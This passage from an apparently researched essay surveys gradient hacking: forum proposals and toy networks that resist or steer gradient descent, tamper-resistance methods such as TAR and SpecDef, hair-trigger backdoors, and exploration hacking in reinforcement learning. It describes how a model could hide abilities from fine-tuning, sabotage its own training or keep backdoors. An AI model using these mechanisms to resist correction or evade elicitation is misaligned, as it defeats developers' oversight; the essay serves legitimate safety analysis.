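Gao returned to the subject later in 2021 in the post *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, which EleutherAI also published. The post sorts proposals by what training eventually does. A convergent gradient hacker settles at a local minimum of the ordinary loss, a nonconvergent one exploits a weakness in the optimizer to avoid settling, and a nonstationary one depends on a loss that changes during training, mostly in reinforcement learning. According to EleutherAI, anyone proposing a gradient hacker must either explain why a particular local minimum also serves the hacker's objective or identify a specific weakness in the optimizer.

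The challenge allows only the convergent kind, because condition 2a requires training to settle and the fixed dataset keeps the loss from changing. The stop-gradient, rounding and reinforcement-learning ideas may well be worth studying, but they cannot lead to a valid submission.

### Two copies of the same circuit

The commenter who had questioned Gao's goal also proposed a fifth method, redundancy. Suppose a network contains two circuits, and either one alone can produce the output that serves the hacker's objective. Changing any single weight in one circuit leaves the output the same, because the other circuit still works. The slope for each weight should therefore be close to zero.

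One objection was that gradient descent doesn't change one weight at a time, so it could alter both circuits together. The commenter answered that the slope for a weight is zero if changing that weight alone has no effect. This is correct, since the gradient lists the slope for each weight with the others held fixed. Another reply was a question about the gradient of min(*x*, *y*), which points to a subtler problem. When *x* and *y* are equal, raising either alone doesn't change the minimum but lowering either alone reduces it, so two copies combined this way are redundant in only one direction.

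Gao gave a more general argument that redundancy cannot work:

1. Let *C*(*u*, *v*) be the function that combines the two copies' outputs, *u* and *v*. Assume that it is continuous, and differentiable except at a countable set of points.
2. To protect the copies, *C* must have zero slope in both *u* and *v* whenever the copies agree.
3. Now let both copies produce the same value *z*, and define *g*(*z*) = *C*(*z*, *z*). By the chain rule, the slope of *g* is the sum of the two slopes in step 2, which is zero for every *z*.
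4. So *g* is constant. As long as the copies agree, their value makes no difference to the output, and they control nothing.

Continuity excludes a staircase, which Gao noted would protect a single copy and make the second unnecessary. The condition about countable sets excludes cases such as the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. A commenter in the thread wrote that all ReLU networks satisfy these assumptions, but this is true only when a single number varies. When two numbers, *x* and *y*, vary, relu(*x*) has a kink at every point of the line *x* = 0, and these points form an uncountable set.

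The commenter pointed out that *C* could still depend on the copies when they disagree. Gao accepted this, but thought a function that ignores the copies when they agree was no use for stabilising different possible functions. The commenter's final reply was that the idea never involved dedicated logic that makes the model fail when the two copies break some rule.

That answer doesn't avoid the argument, because everything after the two copies in the network is a function of their outputs, and *C* can stand for that whole function. The argument's weak point is step 2, because the hacker needs zero slopes only at the values the copies actually take, not at every value on which they might agree.

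*Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021), a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, discusses models that fail on purpose when training changes them. A commenter on the post suggested two circuits that each ruin a different activation the network needs. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the output is (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*), where *u* and *v* are the two circuits' failure signals. When both signals are 1, the output is 0 and its slopes with respect to *u* and *v* are both zero, as the redundancy idea requires. But *C*(*z*, *z*) is (1 − *z*)², which is not constant, so Gao's argument doesn't cover this design.

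The design fails for another reason, which is that the point where both circuits fire is a saddle. With *p* = 1 − *u* and *q* = 1 − *v*, the loss is (*pq* − 1)², the same function as in the two-weight version of Payor's all-zero network. The slopes vanish at the saddle, as the commenter said, but the first reply was right that this guarantees very little. If a nudge lowers both signals to 0.9, the output becomes 0.01, and training keeps lowering the signals until the output is correct and the sabotage is gone.

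The designer could remove the saddle by making the failure saturate, for example by setting its total strength to min(1, *u* + *v*) with both signals at 1. Small changes to one or both signals would then leave the output unchanged. But the weights that produce the signals would be idle, so this version also fails 2a. The redundancy is also unnecessary, since a single signal of strength 2 would have the same effect.

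Someone replying to a comment under Ngo's post asked what would make both circuits fire at the same time, and predicted that training would change that mechanism. The commenter suggested that both could read the same activation, and the response was that training would reduce the weights producing it. In the product example, this is true unless the failure is total. If both signals are 0.9, the output's slope with respect to the signal they share is −0.2, so training can act on the activation behind it. The slope is zero only when both signals are exactly 1.

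Another commenter wondered whether methods that use second derivatives, such as Newton's method, could find and remove hackers that ordinary gradient descent does not. In this design, plain Newton's method would instead restore the sabotage, because it moves to the point where a quadratic approximation of the loss is flat, whether that point is a minimum or a saddle. From *p* = *q* = 0.1, one step takes both numbers to about −0.002, which brings the sabotage back almost completely. Practical second-order methods usually include a correction to avoid saddles.

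### Failing sharply or gradually

The main part of *Thoughts on gradient hacking* examines Hubinger's suggestion that a model could fail on purpose if its objective changed. Ngo distinguishes three ways a model could fail as training pushes some trait in an unwanted direction. It could fail completely once the trait crosses a threshold, fail by an increasing amount, or fail completely with an increasing probability.

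Ngo expected that, with a sharp threshold, training would approach the threshold, cross it because its steps are finite, bounce back and cross again. Whether it bounces depends on how failure changes the loss. Suppose the task contributes (*w* − 3)² to the loss, training starts at *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the model fails when *w* exceeds 1. If failure adds a constant 10 to the loss, it doesn't change the slope on either side of the threshold, so it has no effect on *w*. Training crosses the threshold on its second step and continues to *w* = 3, where the loss is 10, up from 9 at the start.

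If failure instead adds a penalty of 20(*w* − 1) beyond the threshold, the second step takes *w* to 1.08 and the third takes it back to −0.54. It crosses the threshold again three steps later. Under gradient flow, *w* would stop exactly at 1, as it does with the V-shaped penalty, and the kink there would violate 2b in the same way.

Gradual failure leads to a compromise, where the trait stops changing once the penalty for failing balances the benefit of further change. Ngo expected this balance to last only "until something else changes", because the model is always failing slightly, which creates pressure in training to weaken the check. The rounded penalty in the two-weight version of Hubinger's check behaves this way. The probabilistic version applies to reinforcement learning, where training depends on the rewards a model actually receives, so an unlikely failure has no influence until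 it first happens. This version can't be used in the challenge's networks because they are deterministic.

Commenting on a draft of the post, Hubinger said the most concerning case was a deceptive model with essentially perfect loss. Such a model would have to resist only random drift and the general tendencies of the training method, and Hubinger thought gradual failure would "straightforwardly" work as a defense against both. Ngo doubted that perfect loss was relevant to systems that act in the real world, which is too complicated for perfect scores. Condition 1 of the challenge is closer to Ngo's view, because it requires a target where better performance is available.

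Ngo also suggested how an agent could keep its gradient-hacking behaviour from disappearing as soon as it begins. The agent could leave itself messages that persist from one training episode to the next, and later versions that read them would be more likely to continue the behaviour. The messages change the data the model learns from, which makes the agent a nonstationary hacker in Gao's terms.

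One problem in Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* (2022), which Ngo rated two stars out of three for difficulty, is to decide whether the gradient-hacking mechanism in a linked post works and, if not, whether any variant does. The exercise describes gradient hacking as a model choosing its actions partly from observations of its own parameters, which resembles the challenge's requirement that a network read its own weights. But the task is to assess a mechanism, not to build a network, and it has no formal conditions.

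### What ideal gradient descent rules out

Conjecture's post of January 2023, which reports an unsuccessful attempt to construct toy gradient hackers, explains the failure by five properties of ideal gradient descent:

- It changes every parameter at the same time, each according to its own slope, so no connected part of the network has any shelter.
- It takes the direction of steepest descent, not just any direction that lowers the loss. A hacker therefore can't survive by offering an improvement somewhere else.
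- It has no memory, so a hacker can't bargain with it by raising the loss now and lowering it later.
- It uses only first derivatives and ignores how changes to different parameters interact.
- It responds only to the loss infinitesimally close to the current weights, so a cliff a short distance away has no effect.

Because of these properties, the post predicts that training will dismantle a hacker from several directions at once. It predicts that methods such as genetic algorithms, which accept any change that helps, will be much easier to hack than gradient descent.

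But the five properties don't rule out a bad local minimum. All five hold for the one-parameter network built from Wentworth's recipe, and training still returns it to its poor target. The argument assumes that training will change any parameter that contributes to the loss, which is true only where the slope isn't zero. The last property even helps preserve such a minimum.

The post's five properties are more convincing as an explanation of why a hacker can't hold a weight at a value where the task's own loss has a slope, as in Hubinger's check and most of Gao's design. They also explain why partial protection isn't enough. A successful builder has to make all the slopes cancel at the target, including those for the protective mechanism.

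Conjecture thought a hacker might exploit the ways real training departs from the ideal, such as gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. If the limit on the gradient is 1 and the step size is 0.01, no weight can move by more than 0.01 per step, so halving a weight of 100 takes at least 5,000 steps. A hacker with very large weights could therefore last a long time. But the usual form of clipping shortens the update without changing its direction, so training would still remove the hacker eventually. Clipping also wouldn't return the weights to a target if something moved them away from it.

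Poorly conditioned regions, where the loss is very flat in some directions, cause a similar delay. If the loss near a better setting is 0.000001 times the squared distance to it, gradient flow takes about 350,000 units of time to cover half that distance. A single Newton step would cover the whole distance. Conjecture suggested better optimizers as a remedy, and they would work in a simple valley like this one.

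Stop-gradients and other breaks in the gradient's path can protect a gradient hacker indefinitely, as in Gao's design. Developers can find these breaks by inspecting the architecture. They can also record which gradients the training program clips and measure the curvature of the loss. Conjecture therefore expected that developers could spot most of these weaknesses without understanding the network's internals in detail.

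Averaging is the only one of the four departures that the challenge's training rule retains. Training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, so a hacker could raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others to make the slopes for its own weights cancel. This doesn't depend on small batches, although Conjecture listed it as a practical weakness that comes from using them. Small random batches make the cancellation less reliable, and gradient flow on a whole dataset averages too. The one-parameter network relies on this kind of cancellation between its two examples.

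### A hacker that reads its share of a mixture

A simpler construction ignores the inside of the hacker and treats it as one ingredient in a mixture. A good model has zero loss and makes up a share *w* of the mixture. The hacker makes up the rest, 1 − *w*, and can read *w*. Its own loss is some function *f*(*w*). Training adjusts only *w*, and the total loss is assumed to be the weighted average of the two models' losses:

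L(*w*) = *w*·0 + (1 − *w*)*f*(*w*)

Ordinarily *f* would be constant, and training would raise *w* to 1, which would eliminate the hacker. To prevent this, the hacker has to perform worse as its share shrinks. The slope of the total loss is (1 − *w*)*f*′(*w*) − *f*(*w*). If the slope is positive, training lowers *w* and the hacker's share grows.

The borderline case is a slope of zero, which means that *f*′/*f* = 1/(1 − *w*). Integrating both sides gives *f*(*w*) = *c*/(1 − *w*) for some constant *c*. The total loss is then *c* whatever the mixture, because the hacker's loss grows exactly as fast as its share falls. The hacker can do better by subtracting a constant. If *f*(*w*) = 0.2/(1 − *w*) − 0.1, the total loss is 0.1 + 0.1*w*, which rises with the good model's share:

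| Good model's share, *w* | Hacker's own loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 19.9 | 0.199 |

Training therefore moves towards the hacker, even though the good model would have zero loss on its own. The hacker's threat works here because it takes effect gradually and the slope reflects it at every point.

There are several reasons to doubt that this could happen in a real network. The hacker's loss has to grow without limit as its share approaches zero. When a network mixes two models' outputs, their losses also don't usually average in this way. If the correct answer is *x* + 1, and the two models output *x* and *x* + 2, each has a squared error of 1, but their equal mixture is exactly right. Ordinary training doesn't give a model the value of its share, although a large model might infer something about it.

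As it stands, the construction also fails 2a. The slope at *w* = 0 is 0.1, not zero, so training would push *w* below 0 unless the designer stopped it.

A different choice of function solves most of these problems. Suppose the good model gives the correct answer and the hacker overshoots it by 1 + *w* + 4*w*². The network mixes their outputs, so the residual is (1 − *w*)(1 + *w* + 4*w*²), which simplifies to 1 + 3*w*² − 4*w*³, and the loss is the square of the residual.

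| Good model's share, *w* | Hacker's error | Residual of the mixture | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The hacker's error never exceeds 6 in this range. Training that starts anywhere below *w* = 0.5 returns to *w* = 0, where the hacker has complete control, and the loss can reach zero at *w* = 1. Conditions 1 and 2a hold. The slope of the loss is a polynomial in *w*, so a disconnected calculator with shared weights can compute it exactly, which satisfies 2b under the original rules.

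In this network, the hacker protects the target by reading *w*. If the designer freezes the hacker's copy of *w* at 0, the hacker's error stays at 1, the residual becomes 1 − *w*, and training raises *w* until the good model has taken over. The mixture is therefore closer to the informal idea of gradient hacking than a network that sits at a bad minimum with a calculator attached. But the calculator still does nothing useful, because the hacker responds to its share of the mixture and not to the gradient.

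The remaining weakness is that the hacker's internal weights are fixed. Protecting a hacker's influence is much easier than protecting the behavior that makes it a hacker. Suppose training can also change a scale *s* inside the hacker, which multiplies its error and starts at 1. At *w* = 0 the loss is *s*², so training reduces *s* to 0. The hacker keeps its full share of the mixture but now gives correct answers, so it has become a second good model.

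### Gradient steps that run a program

The most powerful construction comes from a paper unrelated to gradient hacking. In *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, Welper (2020) showed that a designer can always modify a network so that gradient descent trains it well. For any program that reads the training data, always halts and outputs weights for a network, Welper builds a larger network around the original one so that gradient descent carries out the program step by step. When training ends, the larger network behaves exactly like the original with the weights that the program chose.

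The program is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves between a finite number of states while reading and writing symbols on tapes. Welper represents each state by a corner of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions. The designer shapes the loss with what Welper calls "barriers" and "slides", so that each training step jumps from the current state's corner to the next state's.

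A triangle with corners A, B and C shows how this works. The program should go from A to B to C, and the loss is 3 at A, 2 at B and 1 at C. The designer sets the loss at the midpoints of the sides to 2.5 between A and B, 1.5 between B and C, and 4 between A and C. At A, the loss falls toward B but rises toward C, even though C has the lowest loss. The training rule jumps all the way to the corner in the steepest downward direction, so it moves from A to B. It then moves from B to C and stays there, because the loss rises in every direction from C.

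The program also needs the correct answers, which are available to the network only through the loss. Welper's first training step copies them into the weights. If a network's output is just a weight *z* that starts at 0, and the loss is ½(*z* − *y*)², the initial slope is −*y*, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets *z* to exactly *y*. Welper deliberately uses the same leak of answers into the network that destroys the target in Larsen's objection to a connected gradient calculator.

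After the first step, switches in the last layers send the output through the part that runs the program. When the program halts, the final step flips the switches again, and the original network takes over with weights read from the machine's tape. No gradients reach the original network directly during training.

The extended network can be fairly small if its loss is allowed to rise during training. For a machine with 10 states, two tapes and 20 symbols on each, the bound on the network's width is then 120 units, apart from those that store the answers. Welper also gives a version whose loss never rises, but it needs a separate unit for nearly every possible configuration of the machine, which raises the bound to about 4.4 million billion. Both versions need fewer than 12 extra layers.

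The construction suggests a way to make training end at deliberately poor weights. Welper never defines which weights count as suitable, so the program could compute a good solution and then output a worse one, as long as the stopping threshold is high enough to allow it. This comes closer than any of the forum proposals to a network that computes which weights it should end at and then makes gradient descent reach them.

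To achieve this, the designer has to supply almost everything, including the program, the extended network, its exact starting weights, the switches and several stop-gradients. The designer also fixes the learning rates and confines some weights to the simplex. Some units multiply values or take square roots, and the rule that jumps between corners is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a variant of gradient descent. Most of this conflicts with the challenge's setup, which uses plain gradient flow in a feedforward network.

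The jumps are essential. In the triangle example, gradient flow starting at A moves halfway towards B, then turns towards C without reaching B. A program that depended on visiting B would skip that step.

The construction also doesn't establish 2a or 2b. Welper's result concerns one starting point, not every start in a small ball around a target, and a rule stops training when the loss falls below a threshold. The result therefore gives no reason to expect the final weights to stay in place if training continued, or to return after a nudge. The training program also computes the gradient, while the network only shapes the loss.

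## Using training instead of hand design to find weights that resist training

An optimiser can search for weights that resist training, so a person doesn't have to choose them by hand. Researchers working on tamper resistance already run such searches. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, and a few steps on harmful examples are often enough to remove its safeguards, so the researchers look for weights that make this harder. The March 2026 post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses their results as evidence that gradient hacking is difficult.

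### The argument from tamper resistance

The post's question is whether a model could hide dangerous abilities from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Before releasing the model, its developers would fine-tune it on some questions and then test it on others. If fine-tuning always brings out what a model can do, the test score is an upper limit on its abilities. To defeat the test, the model would have to influence its weights beforehand so that it still did badly after fine-tuning. The post argues that this should be hard:

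1. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a leading method, optimises a model's weights directly so that fine-tuning won't remove a safety property. Its users control the optimiser and the data.
2. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the result.
3. Either no resistant weights exist, or TAR cannot find them.
4. A model acting from inside can affect only its own activations and outputs. Its developers can intervene on those too, and can also change the training process.
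5. If developers fail with greater means, a model of roughly human intelligence should also find it hard to resist SFT.

Step 4 compares the means available to each side, but their tasks also differ. A tamper-resistant model has to withstand whatever attack someone chooses after its release, while a model that hides its abilities has to withstand only the fine-tuning its developers run. That is an easier task if the model can predict the details of the fine-tuning. The argument also weakens as models become better than their developers at this kind of research.

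According to one comment on the post, the question matters because a recent safety case for using an untrusted model as a monitor relied on supervised fine-tuning to limit how well the model could recognise itself, but had no argument ruling out gradient hacking. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* expresses more concern about "boring failures", such as fine-tuning that needs more examples than developers have.

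### How TAR searches for resistant weights

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses knowledge useful for biological weapons. TAR then repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Calculate which change to the attacked copy's weights would best restore the safeguard.
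3. Apply that change to the original model, along with another that preserves its general abilities.

In symbols, the search minimises

λ₁·E[L_safe(attack(θ))] + λ₂·L_keep(θ)

where E is an average over simulated attacks, L_safe measures how badly the safeguard has failed after an attack, and L_keep measures damage to ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between these aims. For the weapons-related experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

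The choice of L_safe mattered. Training the model to maximise the attacker's loss made that loss shoot up for the first few steps of each simulated attack, but it stayed low in later steps. Training the attacked model's next-word predictions to be as uncertain as possible eventually thwarted the attacker throughout the 64 steps.

Step 3 approximates the attack as adding a fixed amount to the weights, which would mean that any shift in the starting weights survives in full. In reality, changing the starting weights also changes what the attack does. If the attacker's loss is a simple quadratic, and each step covers 5% of the remaining distance to its minimum, only about 4% of the shift survives 64 steps.

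Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity safeguard with 26 fine-tuning attacks, which used 500 steps by default. The test has four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge:

| Safeguard | General knowledge before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
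| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported weaker protection against some learning rates and against methods that train only a small number of added parameters.

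### Later tests of TAR and its successors

Those weak spots proved serious. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted how many fine-tuning steps a model needed to score above 60% on the biosecurity questions:

| Learning rate | With TAR | Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | not within 510 | 93 |
| 0.000005 | 126 | 30 |
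| 0.000008 | 76 | 20 |
| 0.00001 | 66 | 20 |
| 0.00003 | 66 | 10 |

TAR does slow the attacker, but at all except the lowest rate it fails sooner than the post's "several hundred steps" suggests.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched for the most damaging settings of nine attacks, counting only attacked models that kept at least 90% of their score on a general test. The published TAR model lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even before an attack it scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR to three models, reducing average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and having no effect on the other two. A 2025 review they cite found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while the best result under outside testing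 is several hundred.

Newer defences have similar problems. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues tested six of them, not including TAR, on four models. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for up to 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness.

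The one partial exception was a defence called VAA. It kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the model Zephyr throughout the attack, but it had already cut Zephyr's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 beforehand. Zloczower and colleagues note that a longer attack might have succeeded.

### How this differs from the challenge

The goal of tamper resistance is to preserve a behaviour for as long as an attacker's budget allows training, on whatever data the attacker chooses. The weights can move anywhere as long as the behaviour survives, whereas Larsen and Kwa's challenge requires the weights to return to one point, on one fixed dataset, however long training lasts. A tamper-resistant model also doesn't have to read its weights or compute a gradient.

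A solution to one problem can therefore fail to solve the other. The one-parameter network built from Wentworth's recipe meets the challenge but has almost no tamper resistance. Fine-tuning it on one new example, with input 0 and correct answer 3, moves θ smoothly from 0 to 3, where the network also fits the original data perfectly. Conversely, a model whose refusals survived any amount of fine-tuning would fail condition 2a if one irrelevant weight drifted.

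TAR also doesn't look specifically for a bad local minimum. Rosati and colleagues considered and rejected that approach because such minima are rare in large networks, finding them is computationally intractable, and adding noise to training can dislodge the weights anyway. Builders of toy examples avoid the search problem because they can choose the architecture and dataset to suit the weights they want.

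### Why a failed search is weaker than a proof

A search covers only the weight settings it can reach, whereas a proof of impossibility would cover all of them. With 100 weights, for example, Safran and Shamir's network would reach its worst minimum in only about one in 10³⁰ training runs from a random start. TAR's search is more directed, but it is limited by its short simulated attacks, its approximate gradient and the need to preserve the model's general abilities.

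Rosati and colleagues give a practical example of weights that earlier searches missed. Their method, SpecDef, uses a formula to make some of a model's layers stretch their inputs enormously, and adds layers that cancel the stretching. The model behaves as before, but ordinary fine-tuning breaks it almost immediately.

A network with two weights and output *w*₁·*w*₂·*x* shows why. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct answer 3, and the step size is 0.01. Each pair of weights below gives the same output before training:

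| *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Output before training | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 9.9975 | 0.100025 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | about 40,000 |

The last row works like SpecDef. The slope with respect to *w*₂ is so steep that an ordinary step goes far past the answer. An attacker can remove this steepness by multiplying the two weights together and splitting the product evenly between them. For large models, Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can undo this kind of defence by adding layers, with an overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model. SpecDef also wouldn't help with the challenge, because gradient flow never overshoots. In this example, the steep slope makes gradient flow halve the error about 330,000 times faster than it does from (1, 1).

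The middle row illustrates a different possibility, choosing weights so that one known training step produces a particular result. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that a designer can, in general, rearrange a network's weights, without changing its behaviour, so that one gradient step on harmless data makes it give a chosen forbidden answer. They also trained language models that passed safety tests but misbehaved after a single harmless update.

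The March 2026 post defines gradient hacking broadly, as a model choosing outputs so that updates suit its objectives. Steering one predictable update fits that definition better than resisting hundreds of unknown ones, and TAR's failure is little evidence against such steering. But the effect may not last. In the two-weight example, a second step on the same data takes the output from 5 back to about 1, and after many more swings it settles at 3. The designer also needs to know the data and the step size in advance.

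The post acknowledges that current tamper-resistance methods may not be very good, and that they usually modify a finished model, whereas a model with its own goals might emerge earlier in training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) intervenes earlier by filtering dangerous material out of the original training data, and the post describes its protection as much more persistent. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model took 126 steps to pass 60% at the highest learning rate, about twice as many as TAR, and didn't reach 60% within 510 steps at the next-highest rate. But never having learned something is different from hiding it, so this result is little evidence of whether a model could conceal what it knows.

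One commenter gave a more theoretical reason to think resistance is hard. If stochastic gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning, as some researchers conjecture, then suitable evidence can reverse anything a model has learned, and a model in SFT has no control over the evidence. The commenter admitted this is far from a proof. The one-parameter network supports part of the idea, since training on one well-chosen example moves it to the better setting, although training on its original dataset never does. Another commenter doubted that training is always reversible in practice, and asked what loss could make a network unlearn a general method for modular arithmetic.

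The tamper-resistance results are therefore good evidence that current search methods struggle to find lasting resistance in large models, but much weaker evidence that weights with that resistance don't exist.

### Why reinforcement learning is different

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers supply the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, so a model can avoid learning an ability by never using it.

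A single parameter *z* is enough to show the difference. Let it set the probability of the right answer, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). SFT with the usual loss for language models, −ln *p*, pushes *z* up with strength 1 − *p*. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise pushes it up with average strength *p*(1 − *p*):

| Probability of the right answer | Push from SFT | Average push from reinforcement learning |
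|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

A model that almost never gives the right answer gets a strong correction from supervised fine-tuning and almost none from reinforcement learning. Researchers call a model's deliberate use of this effect exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude that it could make reinforcement learning fail on sufficiently capable models. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research report that a model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect later training, but this reasoning has not been shown to let the model resist that training.

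Commenters on the March 2026 post suggested that a model might also resist SFT indirectly, by using reinforcement learning to acquire a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. Developers might be unable to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger. If no fine-tuning example activates the weights behind the backdoor, those weights are idle. Idle weights would fail the challenge but could be enough to preserve a behaviour.

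### Would a toy example need situational awareness?

In another forum discussion in 2026, a commenter predicted that nobody would find a toy example of gradient hacking, because gradient hacking requires a model to understand its own situation quite well. If this is right, neither hand design nor small-scale searches will produce an example.

The prediction is plausible for a model that invents its own strategy. Such a model would have to recognise that it is in training, predict the updates and work out which outputs would steer them, and no tiny network could do this.

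But a designer can supply the knowledge that a large model would have to infer. The challenge gives the network its own weights, and the designer knows the dataset and the training rule. With that knowledge built in, a few fixed calculations can be enough to protect a bad target, as in the mixture where a hacker reads its share of control. Such a mechanism can work without situational awareness, though that awareness might explain how a model discovers the mechanism.

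The disagreement is partly about definitions. The commenter counted as gradient hacking any case where a model gives good outputs but makes the gradients do something its developers don't want. Gradient hacking in this sense doesn't require a bad local minimum, and it may well depend on flexible reasoning that a toy network can't reproduce. Someone pointed out in reply that with fixed training data, the valleys in the loss landscape exist before any agent inside the model forms an intention, although what the agent wants could help explain why a valley is there.
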